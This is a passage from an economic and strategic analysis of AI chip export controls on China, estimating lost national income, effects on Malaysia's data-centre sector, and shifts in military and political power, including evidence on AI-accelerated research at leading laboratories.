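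There is better evidence that constrained companies adapted than that the constraints improved their methods. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was chip bans rather than money. Some of its engineering went into working around the H800's slow links, which would have been unnecessary with unrestricted chips. With more chips, its researchers could also have tested more ideas. Scarcity may still encourage risky attempts to save compute, because a small developer loses less from a failed run than a developer training at the frontier does. Epoch AI makes this argument but notes that OpenAI and Google, with plenty of chips, produced most of the major advances.

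Even if the controls caused some innovation, China would keep little of the advantage while its companies publish. If DeepSeek finds a way to halve the cost of training, American laboratories can use the same method on many more chips. The compute gap stays the same if the method works equally well in training runs of every size, and widens if it works better in large ones. Secrecy would protect the advantage, but China would then lose the outside developers who use and improve its open models.

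### What slower efficiency growth does to the lag

Suppose that the leader's methods become six times as efficient each year, but the excluded state's become only four times as efficient. Training compute on both sides still grows 4.2-fold a year, within the range of four- to fivefold that Cunningham and colleagues give for the period since 2010. For a state that starts with 25 times less compute, the lag after *t* years is

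*lag = (ln 25 + t × ln(6 ÷ 4)) ÷ (ln 6 + ln 4.2)*

The lag starts at 12 months and grows by a month and a half every year. The table compares this with other rates. The lowest rate, 2.45, is the square root of six and represents an extreme case in which the state keeps its own half of the gains but receives none of the shared half that Mertens and colleagues measured.

| Excluded state's yearly efficiency factor | Gap in effective compute after 3 years | Lag after 3 years (months) | Lag after 5 years (months) |
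|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (same as the leader) | 25 to 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 43 to 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 84 to 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 2.45 | 370 to 1 | 22 | 29 |

Slower efficiency gains have less effect on when the state reaches any fixed capability. If the factor were four instead of six, the state would match the leader's present model in 28 months instead of 22, with no additional chips.

The gap compounds only if the state keeps missing some of the gains. If it gets every new method six months late, its lag rises once, from 12 months to about 15, and stays there. In the long run, whether the state's efficiency grows more slowly or just with a fixed delay therefore matters more than the size of the initial handicap. China's record so far looks more like a fixed delay. If its efficiency had grown by a factor of four instead of six since 2023, its lag should have increased by more than four months, yet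 K3's lag was near the bottom of the range for those years. However, distillation may have hidden some of the difference, and it will hide less if the new safeguards work.

AI tools could cause an excluded state to fall further behind over time instead of trailing by a fixed delay. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research about 9 percent more productive. At that rate, researchers limited to models eight points below the best, the average gap for open-weight models in early 2026, would be about half as productive as those with the best models. The leader would then find new methods faster, use them to build better models and give those models to its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without more compute or staff only if each point added at least 15 percent,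 but a weaker effect could still widen the gap. The 9 percent figure relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Chinese researchers can also still use some American models, which could reduce their disadvantage.

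## Estimating the loss of national income

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much income China loses by going without foreign AI chips. The closest figures cover semiconductors or high technology as a whole, and most predate the surge in AI spending. The loss can still be roughly estimated, either by valuing the missing chips at the prices Chinese buyers pay or by treating chips as an input to the whole economy, as economists have done for energy.

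### Estimates for wider restrictions

The closest to a direct estimate is Oxford Economics' *Implications of US semiconductor export controls for China* (2023). The consultancy expected the controls to lower China's GDP by about 0.05 percent in 2023 and by up to 0.8 percent in total between 2024 and 2026. It expected most of the harm to come later because Chinese companies had stockpiles, China's main suppliers still had waivers, and restricted chips would make up a growing share of industry's purchases. It also expected China's own investment in chipmaking to offset only part of the loss. These figures date from less than four months after ChatGPT came out, and AI chips account for an unknown part of them.

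Barclays estimated that the chip restrictions could cost China up to 0.6 percent of its GDP, or 3 percent in a worst case (Pan, *Tech war*). Cerdeiro, Mano and colleagues (2021) found in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* that splitting the world into separate technology blocs could cost many economies about 5 percent of GDP, but their scenarios cover far more than chips.

Jinji and Ozawa (2024), in *Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China*, modelled trade among 89 countries with data from 2016. In their severe case, selling high-technology goods between the United States and China becomes 20 percent more expensive, which cuts that trade by about 60 percent, and each country loses 80 percent of its access to the other's technology. Economic welfare falls by 0.41 percent in both countries. In another case, the United States alone restricts its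 exports of these goods to every country, and China's welfare hardly changes because Chinese factories make more of the goods.

That result depends on the model's assumption that buyers switch very easily between goods from different countries, with an elasticity of substitution of 6. The assumption does not hold for AI chips, because buyers cannot replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's nearly so easily.

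Hwang (2026), in *The economics of compute export controls*, suggests input-output tables as a more suitable tool. These tables record what each industry buys from the others, so economists could use one to trace a chip shortage through cloud companies, AI developers and their customers. Hwang, an economist who works for the Canadian government, says nobody has built one for AI compute. A reader replied that the data may not exist, since outsiders know little about which Chinese companies rent which chips, how easily one chip can replace another, or how many chips smugglers bring in.

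### Valuing the missing chips

Of the Chinese companies that now miss out on chips, the first in line would have paid close to the black-market price and the last only the world price. If demand falls along a straight line between those two prices, the missing chips were worth more than they would have cost by half the premium, on average:

*loss = ½ × price premium × number of missing chips*

This calculation is illustrative because several of its inputs are guesses. A server with eight B300s counts as about 20 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. McGuire reports that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, so without them it might have bought a fifth of that output, or 4.6 million. Chinese companies will make perhaps 1.1 million, including Huawei's 880,000, which leaves a shortfall of 3.5 million.

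The B300 server prices given earlier were about $1.0 million in April and $2.8 million in early November, compared with $550,000 in the United States. These prices imply a premium per H100-equivalent of $22,500 in April and $112,500 in November.

*April: ½ × $22,500 × 3.5 million ≈ $39 billion*

*November: ½ × $112,500 × 3.5 million ≈ $197 billion*

China's GDP is roughly $20 trillion, so the loss would be 0.2 percent of GDP if April's price lasted a whole year and 1 percent if November's did.

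Buyers who get smuggled chips also lose money, because they pay a premium. That premium is a loss to China only if it goes abroad, for example to a supplier in Singapore rather than a middleman in Shenzhen. Smugglers may have brought in about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The 3.5 million figure includes these chips, so the formula already counts half the premium on each. If foreigners receive the whole premium, the other half adds $7 billion to the loss at April's price and $34 billion at November's. Hwang projects that smuggling could reach about 4 percent of American chip output in 2026, or roughly one million H100-equivalents, which would raise those additions to $11 billion and $56 billion.

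The table shows how the loss changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Loss at April's price | Loss at November's price |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration as above | $39 billion | $197 billion |
| China would have bought an eighth of Nvidia's output | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| China would have bought a quarter | $52 billion | $262 billion |
| Demand follows a curve instead of a straight line | $27 billion | $104 billion |
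| Foreigners receive the premiums on 600,000 smuggled chips | $46 billion | $231 billion |

The price is the most important input but also the least reliable. The November figure is an asking price. The April figure is better supported, but it predates the US restrictions on remote access.

The estimate in the table that China would have bought an eighth of the chips is based on capital spending. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones do, so China accounts for an eighth of the two countries' total. Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire thinks Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they can't get chips. If so, an eighth is too low for a China with free access. Epoch AI estimates that chips for China made up 15 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal. Using that share instead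 would give losses of $26 billion and $132 billion.

The estimated loss also depends on the shape of the demand curve. The curve in the table assumes that a 1 percent increase in price always cuts purchases by the same percentage. Under that assumption, a few buyers value chips very highly and the rest value them only a little above the world price, so the average missing chip is worth less.

Unrestricted access would also have raised the world price, because Nvidia could not quickly have made enough extra chips to meet Chinese demand. If an American server had cost a fifth more, the loss at April's price would have been $30 billion. Chinese companies also filled some of the gap by renting chips abroad. If they added half a million H100-equivalents this way in 2026, the loss would be a seventh smaller.

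On the other hand, the price a company will pay for a chip leaves out benefits that the company cannot charge for. Moonshot and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, and many of the Chinese companies that use them pay the developers nothing. When a chip shortage delays one of these models, those companies lose income that black-market chip prices do not reflect.

### Chips as an input to the economy

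Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What If?* that if Germany stopped importing Russian gas, oil and coal, its GDP would fall by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. They treated energy as an input that German companies combine with labour, machines and materials. The loss then depends on how much the economy spends on the input and how easily companies can replace it.

In one example from Bachmann and colleagues, energy makes up 4 percent of spending and supply falls by 10 percent. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.4 percent of output, which is too low because each remaining unit of energy becomes more valuable as supplies shrink. If companies could not replace any of the energy, output would fall by the full 10 percent. Bachmann and colleagues cautiously assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.04, which allows very little replacement, and estimated a loss of about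 1.5 percent.

The same method works for AI chips. Let *s* be the share of national income a country would spend on chips if it had free access, *q* the fraction of those chips it can still get, and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between chips and everything else. Compared with free access, output is then

*[s × q^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))*

When *σ* is 1, this becomes *q^s*. The country saves what it would have paid for the missing imports, so its income falls by less than its output.

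At the quantities and American price used above, China would spend about $127 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of GDP, on chips and the servers that hold them. Without foreign chips, it would have 24 percent of the quantity it wanted. The table shows the loss of income, after subtracting the money saved on imports, if spending were 0.6 percent of GDP and for two larger shares.

| Share of income spent on chips with free access | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | σ = 1 | Easy to replace (σ = 2) |
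|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 3.1% | 1.2% |

Chinese prices suggest which column applies. The harder chips are to replace, the more their price rises when most of them disappear. In April a server in China cost 1.8 times the American price, which implies an elasticity of about 2.4. In November it cost 5.1 times the American price, which implies about 0.9. With a spending share of 0.6 percent, these elasticities give losses of about 0.1 and 0.5 percent of GDP, the same as the calculation with a curved demand line. The two methods agree because they describe the same buyers. The input method is more useful for estimating the loss if chips become a larger part of the economy.

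*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) applies a similar production function to AI. Its model treats chips, data centres and trained models as a separate kind of capital, and political distance between countries makes cross-border investment more expensive. The resulting losses range from 0.42 to 1.02 percent of lifetime consumption and depend more on the elasticity of substitution than on any other parameter. But the model gives AI capital a weight of 10 to 20 percent in production, far more than China now spends on chips, and its barriers raise costs instead of cutting off supply.

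A glassworks that loses its gas has to stop making glass it already has customers for, while most companies without AI chips carry on as before and miss out on improvements. This suggests a higher elasticity for chips than for gas, at least for now, though a company that has reorganised its work around AI would find chips much harder to do without. China may also benefit less than Germany did from having time to adjust. Germany's need for energy was fairly stable while it looked for new suppliers, whereas China's demand for AI compute is growing quickly, possibly faster than Huawei can increase production.

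### How much AI will add to growth

The share of income that China would spend on chips in 2030 depends on how useful AI becomes, and economists disagree widely about that. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that within ten years AI would affect about 4.6 percent of the work in the American economy and make it about 14 percent cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. With some extra investment, GDP would rise by roughly 1 percent.

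Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates how automation affects the economy, can generate simulated growth above 20 percent a year. In the model, more compute lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out this feedback and bases its estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots and similar tools, which were much weaker than current models.

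A simple way to compare the two forecasts is to suppose that exclusion delays all of AI's economic benefits by the same amount of time. If AI adds *g* to yearly growth and exclusion causes an extra lag of *L* years, the share of income lost is

*1 − (1 + g)^(−L)*

Moonshot's forecast suggested that a leading Chinese developer could fall behind by an extra six months. The next table applies that delay to the whole economy.

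| AI's contribution to yearly growth | Loss from an extra six-month lag | For China |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points (close to Acemoglu) | 0.05% of income | $10 billion a year |
| 1 percentage point | 0.5% | $100 billion a year |
| 20 percentage points (possible in GATE) | 9% | $1.7 trillion a year |

The highest figure is about 170 times the lowest, although China has the same chips and the same lag in every row. The losses calculated from price premiums, 0.2 to 1 percent of GDP, equal the cost of a six-month lag if AI added about 0.4 to 2 percentage points to yearly growth.

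An extra six-month lag in the best models could delay the rest of the economy by less or more than six months. Many companies take years to adopt a new tool, and for them the table overstates the loss. But a shortage of chips for running models could delay companies by more than six months.

Which rules a government will accept in exchange for chips therefore depends heavily on how much it expects AI to add to growth. A government that expects a tenth of a percentage point has little economic reason to accept inconvenient rules, while one that expects 20 points would accept almost any.

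### Offsets and extra costs

Some Chinese companies gain from the embargo. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market was 66 percent in 2024, but its chief executive put it at zero by the time the article was published.

Huawei's revenue is much larger than China's gain. The engineers and factories that make its chips could have made something else, and any extra profit comes from Chinese buyers paying higher prices, which only moves money within the country. The real cost is the extra labour, materials and foreign memory needed for each unit of computing power. By the earlier price comparison, Huawei's cheaper 950 chip offers about half as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as a B300. If that ratio held for everything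 Huawei sells, its customers could have bought the same arithmetic from Nvidia for $6 billion less. The net cost to China is smaller because some of that $6 billion is profit that stays in the country.

The gain could be larger in the long run. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's domestic AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030. If a Chinese chipmaker learned enough from those sales to compete abroad, it would bring in income that China might never have earned with free access to Nvidia's chips. But most of the spending in that market would still be Chinese companies paying other Chinese companies.

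A subsidy to a chipmaker moves money from taxpayers to the company, so the country loses only if the money would have done more good elsewhere. Subsidies can also make the loss look smaller than it is, because they lower the price of Chinese chips and so reduce what buyers will pay for smuggled ones. An estimate of the loss should include only the subsidies that Beijing added because of the controls.

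Extra electricity costs little by comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the system, the 1.5 million chips that Huawei may make in 2026 would use 19 terawatt-hours a year if they ran constantly. That electricity would cost $1.5 billion at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if all of that spending were extra, it would add less than 4 percent to the loss at April's prices.

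Lower spending on data centres is harder to classify. The 3.5 million missing H100-equivalents would have cost about $96 billion at American prices. Buying them would not have raised China's GDP directly, because national accounts subtract imports. But Chinese companies would have supplied the buildings, cooling and power equipment. If servers make up three-fifths of a data centre's cost, these would have cost another $64 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP.

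Whether China loses that $64 billion depends on what the builders do instead. If they find other work, the country loses little beyond the value of the chips. But China has had a long property slump, so some construction workers and suppliers of building materials may have been idle. In that case, the loss at April's price could be well above 0.2 percent of GDP for a few years.

### Countries without AI chipmakers

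Malaysia makes no AI chips, but it profited from gaps in the American controls by renting Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that data centres' share of approved investment rose from 0.4 percent in 2021 to 43.9 percent in the first half of 2026. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), the data-centre sector has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021.

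Investors began to worry shortly before the November 2026 rule. In the week of 10 November, YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, over its possible dealings with Megaspeed. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. After Washington announced the rule, shares in another company, MN Holdings, fell as much as 19 percent in a day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

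The rule can also hurt data centres with no Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. One banker told Teoh that a data centre without chips had nothing to offer, even though demand still exceeded supply.

In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the capacity operators in Southeast Asia have signed for "may not happen". Some of it might never have been built anyway. The former manager said operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, even though they may later have to pay a penalty for not using it. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum power demand of 23.5 gigawatts, about 17 times the capacity that Teoh reports.

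Approved investment also overstates what Malaysians would earn, because much of the money is spent on imported servers and many of the profits go to foreign owners. Mustaffa puts approved investment in data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit for the first nine months of 2026, or about 165 billion a year. If half of these projects were cancelled, and a fifth of their cost would have gone to local workers and suppliers, Malaysia would lose about 16 billion ringgit, or 0.8 percent of a GDP of roughly 2 trillion. The loss in any one year would be smaller, because building takes several years. But Malaysia would also lose taxes, rents and electricity sales for as long as the data centres would have operated.

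These assumptions are rough, but Malaysia could plausibly lose as large a share of its income as China does. Results from trade models are consistent with this. Toledo and Montes-Rojas cite evidence that countries connecting rival blocs gain most when the blocs are partly separated, and that the gains shrink as the separation becomes complete. In Jinji and Ozawa's model, Singapore's welfare falls by 0.98 percent when the United States restricts high-technology exports to every country, while China's hardly changes.

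If a coalition asked Malaysia to join, Malaysia would probably lose its Chinese customers either way. It would have to stop renting them the coalition's chips if it joined, and it would have no new chips to rent to anyone if it refused. The penalty for staying out would therefore include only the income lost from its other customers.

Most countries have neither AI chipmakers nor a large data-centre business. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that only a handful of states can afford to train frontier models, because the cost grows 2 to 3.5 times each year. The others would therefore lose little ability to train their own models under a chip embargo. Their companies could still subscribe to foreign models or run open-weight ones in data centres abroad.

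The loss would be much greater if the coalition also withheld its models. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and companies in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments prepare for such a cut-off by running open-weight models on computers they control. Running models takes far fewer chips than training them, but a state under an embargo would still have to obtain those chips.

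## Estimating the loss of military and political power

A state can grow richer every year and still lose military and political power, because its power depends on what its rivals can do. Suppose that China's compute grew by half in a year while America's tripled. America would go from having 6 times as much compute as China to having 12 times as much, the ratio Rhodium Group projects for 2027 under strict controls. Chinese companies would have more compute than before and would probably earn more from it, but China's share of the two countries' total would fall from 14 percent to 8 percent.

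The strategic part of the penalty is therefore a difference between two relative positions:

*strategic loss = share of power as a member − share of power as an outsider*

How much military and political power a state loses depends on which rival it is worried about. An embargo would weaken China against the United States, but not against a neighbour that also lacked chips.

Power also need not fall in proportion to compute. CSIS compares AI with nuclear deterrence, where a state can deter an attack with far fewer warheads than its rival has. In its view, China can do without parity if it concentrates enough compute for one laboratory to match the American ones. A fall from 14 to 8 percent would then matter much less if at least one Chinese laboratory could still keep up.

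### What the available measures capture

No single number measures a state's strategic position in AI. Some of the indicators in use are based on counts or tests, while others are little more than informed opinion.

| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | At least 50,000 Chinese-made chips in China; over 300,000 B300s planned at one site in Texas | News and company reports; China may have larger clusters |
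| Share of world compute | About 14 percent for China | Estimate, uncertain by a factor of about two |
| AI agents running at once | About 350,000 for China and 2.1 million elsewhere | Rough calculation, explained below |
| Lag in hacking | About six months | One set of government tests |
| Lag in other military uses | No established figure | Judgement |
| Influence through data centres abroad | Chip sales only | Judgement |

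The size of a state's largest cluster determines how quickly it can train one very large model. In December 2025 the largest data centre in operation was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire put at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s. He warned that if China imported three million H200s in 2026 and four companies shared them equally, each could build a cluster almost three times that size. Grunewald thinks roughly 40,000 had arrived by November, enough for a cluster about a seventh the size of Colossus.

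The size of the largest cluster matters less if a frontier model takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did. At 30 percent utilization, Colossus could perform that many 8-bit operations in about a week. Meituan's cluster would need about 11 months at the pace Cunningham estimates. That is a serious delay, but a state could shorten it by pooling several clusters of that size. CSIS notes reports that Chinese developers already train models across more than one data centre, which makes the size of the largest site matter even less.

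A state's share of world compute better indicates how much AI work it can do in total. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That ratio of about 3 to 1 understates the US lead in compute, because more than 40 percent of the Chinese total consisted of H20s and similarly weak chips. National shares also don't show how much of the compute a government could take over for military work.

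An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for instance by writing and running programs. The number a state can run at once is

*agents = compute available ÷ compute used by each agent*

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that gives a rough value for the compute each agent uses. The agents spent a combined 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety and used about $18,000 worth of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At the November 2026 rent of $7.19 per chip-hour, $22.50 would pay for about three B300s for an hour, or eight H100-equivalents. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents could then support about 350,000 such agents, and the rest of the world's could support 2.1 million. Using only the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count, China could run about 110,000.

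These totals assume that every chip runs only agents, and agents on simpler tasks would need much less compute. The ratio between the two sides is more reliable than the totals, but it treats a Chinese agent as equal to an American one. If the American agents run on better models, the gap in useful work is wider.

Lag in months is the closest measure of military capability, but the only published test of this kind covers hacking, where Kimi K3 was about six months behind. Even that figure is doubtful because of secrecy. CSIS suggests that the United States may discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. American laboratories also hold back models. Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and according to 机器之心, the November model is markedly more capable than the strongest model the company has released.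 The gap between public models may therefore differ considerably from the gap between the models that each government could use in a crisis.

### Weapons and surveillance that need few chips

Many military uses of AI need very little compute. A drone that recognises vehicles has to run its model on a small onboard chip, because an enemy can jam its radio link. Training such a model is also cheap, as the $5 image classifier described by Pilz and colleagues shows. A state building a million of these drones would worry more about the supply of motors, batteries and explosives than about Nvidia's data-centre chips, so an embargo on those chips would hardly affect its production.

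Surveillance needs more compute, but an excluded state could probably still get enough. A government that wanted a language model to read 10,000 tokens of text (roughly 7,500 words) a day from each of 1.4 billion people would need to process 14 trillion tokens a day. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips can process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day with the full V4 model, so the government would need about 47,000 to 72,000 such chips. That is 3 to 5 percent of what Huawei may make in 2026, and a smaller model would need fewer. Analysing everyone's video would take far more compute.

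Hacking at the frontier depends heavily on having one of the best models. Running the model may be the easier part. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 allowed up to a million tokens for each of the hardest tasks. At that length, DeepSeek's Huawei chips could run a million attempts in five to eight hours. Real operations may use much longer attempts, but a million more attempts help little if the model lacks the skill, as K3 apparently did on the browser tasks.

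A late start is also a bigger disadvantage in hacking than in drone warfare. Tanks change slowly, so software that recognises them is nearly as useful a year later. But a model that finds software flaws is much less useful once defenders have used a similar model to find and repair them. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within the first weeks of a project to secure it. If an excluded state's models reached that level a year later, many of those flaws might already have been repaired.

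Two things reduce the loss. First, Anthropic says defenders now find flaws faster than they can repair them, so some stay open for a long time. Second, when an American company repairs a widely used program, Chinese users can install the repair too. But software that only China uses doesn't get these repairs, and a rival could search it for flaws with a better model than its owners have.

Automated AI research needs both the best models and a lot of compute, because agents must train other models to find out which ideas work. An embargo should therefore hurt it more than any other use of AI.

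### Whether a small lead could become decisive

A lead in AI could grow by itself if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor. CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) will dominate for a century.

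The arithmetic shows how a modest lead could grow. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-month lag is worth 7 points. If the leader's pace doubled and the follower's didn't, the gap after another year would be

*7 + (28 − 14) = 21 points*

That is about the difference between DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the follower's pace also doubled, six months after the leader's, the gap would grow to 14 points and stay there. A lead therefore keeps growing only if the follower never gets the speed-up or the leader's pace keeps rising.

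To gain a decisive advantage, even a state with a large lead in test scores would have to turn that lead into a way to overcome a rival's armed forces, such as by disabling their command systems, before the rival caught up. Factories, soldiers and nuclear weapons limit what better software can achieve, and no benchmark measures whether a state could turn its lead into such a capability.

Anthropic describes several ways the acceleration could fade. Present methods might never give models the judgement to choose good research problems. Human review could limit progress once models write code faster than people can check it. Chips or electricity could also run short, in which case today's abilities would spread widely while the most advanced models stopped improving. Anthropic thinks this outcome is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has yet levelled off.

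A shortage of compute would slow the leader's acceleration, but it would not necessarily help an excluded state. Anthropic writes that as models take over the labour of research, running an experiment takes almost no human time but still uses compute. China would then find it harder than it does now to make up for missing chips with skilled researchers, because skilled labour would be cheap everywhere while chips would still be expensive.

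The leaders might also slow down on purpose. Kaplan argues that laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are unsure they can control the results. OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that each laboratory cross a common limit only after it can understand and monitor its models to an agreed level.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Experts were already divided in July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the subject. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records that some observers expected rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as one more software tool for researchers. Much better data have since appeared, mostly from Anthropic.

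By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and in the second quarter a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, which Anthropic also thinks was somewhat high.

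The effect on research as a whole seems to be smaller. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). AP reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but extra chips and staff could account for part of that increase.

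In September, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of work, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude led 26 percent of the work in August (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), compared with less than 1 percent in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

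If that 26 percent had taken a quarter of everyone's time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would go

*1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast*

The true figure may be higher, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. But the estimate fits Anthropic's statement that its research was not yet twice as fast. The estimate relies on Claude's ratings of its own role, so an outside check would be useful.

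METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, carried out such a check in October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Tests of public models help only partly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

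Google's evidence suggests a slower change. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research from start to finish. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

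The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. The News International describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is compatible with partial automation. Google may also have changed its view in the weeks between the two accounts. Its executives have a commercial reason to stress self-improvement. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called the industry's trillion-dollar building programme a bet on self-improvement and admitted that present revenue cannot justify the spending.

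So far, AI has moderately sped up research at the leading laboratories, and an excluded state probably has time to copy much of the gain. The rapid growth in AI's share of research is more worrying for that state. If a follower's use of AI in research ran six months behind Anthropic's, its models would have led less than 1 percent of the work in August, while Claude led 26 percent. A six-month lag mattered little when AI did almost none of the research, but it could matter much more if AI's share keeps rising.

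### Data centres abroad as a source of influence

A country that builds another's AI data centres gains some influence over it. The host depends on the supplier for replacement chips and software, and the supplier's government can threaten to withhold them. Companies in allied countries felt a similar dependence when Anthropic switched off its two best models in June 2026.

The chip shortage has kept China largely out of this business. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. He concluded that AI is largely absent from the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

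The United States intended to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s in 2025. McGuire calculates that these had as much processing power as half of all the AI chips Huawei made that year, even on his high forecast of Huawei's output, which turned out to be about right. To match that sale, Beijing would have had to export half of Huawei's output while Chinese companies were short of chips.

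McGuire, who wants Washington to keep its chip export controls, expects that China would offer developing countries cheap, subsidised data centres if it had more chips. His evidence predates Huawei's plan to rent out Ascend 950 clusters worldwide. That plan may give China a first foothold abroad, although Huawei could serve foreign customers from data centres in China.

China's open models give it a source of influence that needs no data centres of its own. A foreign company that builds its products on Qwen or DeepSeek has some reason to want good relations with China. But Beijing cannot switch off a model the company has already downloaded, whereas Washington can stop the next shipment of chips. Analysts can count chips and downloads, but they have to judge how far either would change a government's foreign policy.

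## Whether the penalty exceeds the cost of joining

By the rough estimates above, going without foreign AI chips costs China between $39 billion and $197 billion a year. Nordhaus could compare the penalty for staying out directly with the cost of joining, because customs officers collect a tariff on imports as they arrive. A chip embargo is less dependable because some chips still get through, the coalition may back down, and a state that accepts the rules may never receive the chips.

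### Adding leaks and broken promises to the inequality

Let *D* be the yearly loss from a complete cut-off, and *x* the share of denied chips that still gets through. Let *h* be the chance that the coalition holds to its threat, and *r* the chance that members really receive chips. A state that stays out gets the full value of the chips if the coalition backs down, and only the share *x* if it doesn't. A state that joins gets the full value if the coalition delivers, and is otherwise left with the same share *x*:

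*value outside = D × [(1 − h) + h × x]*

*value inside = D × [r + (1 − r) × x]*

The difference between the two is the expected penalty, so the state joins if

*D × (1 − x) × (h + r − 1) > C*

where *C* is the cost of joining. If a government puts both chances at 50 percent, the penalty is zero however badly it needs chips, because it is as likely to get them outside as inside.

Leaks are the easiest of the three factors to estimate. China had a shortfall of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If smugglers brought in 600,000 and Chinese companies rented another 500,000, leaks covered about 30 percent of the shortfall. The two probabilities in the table are guesses.

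| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| China's loss from a cut-off (*D*) | $39 billion | $197 billion |
| Share of denied chips that gets through (*x*) | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the coalition keeps its threat (*h*) | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that members receive chips (*r*) | 60% | 95% |
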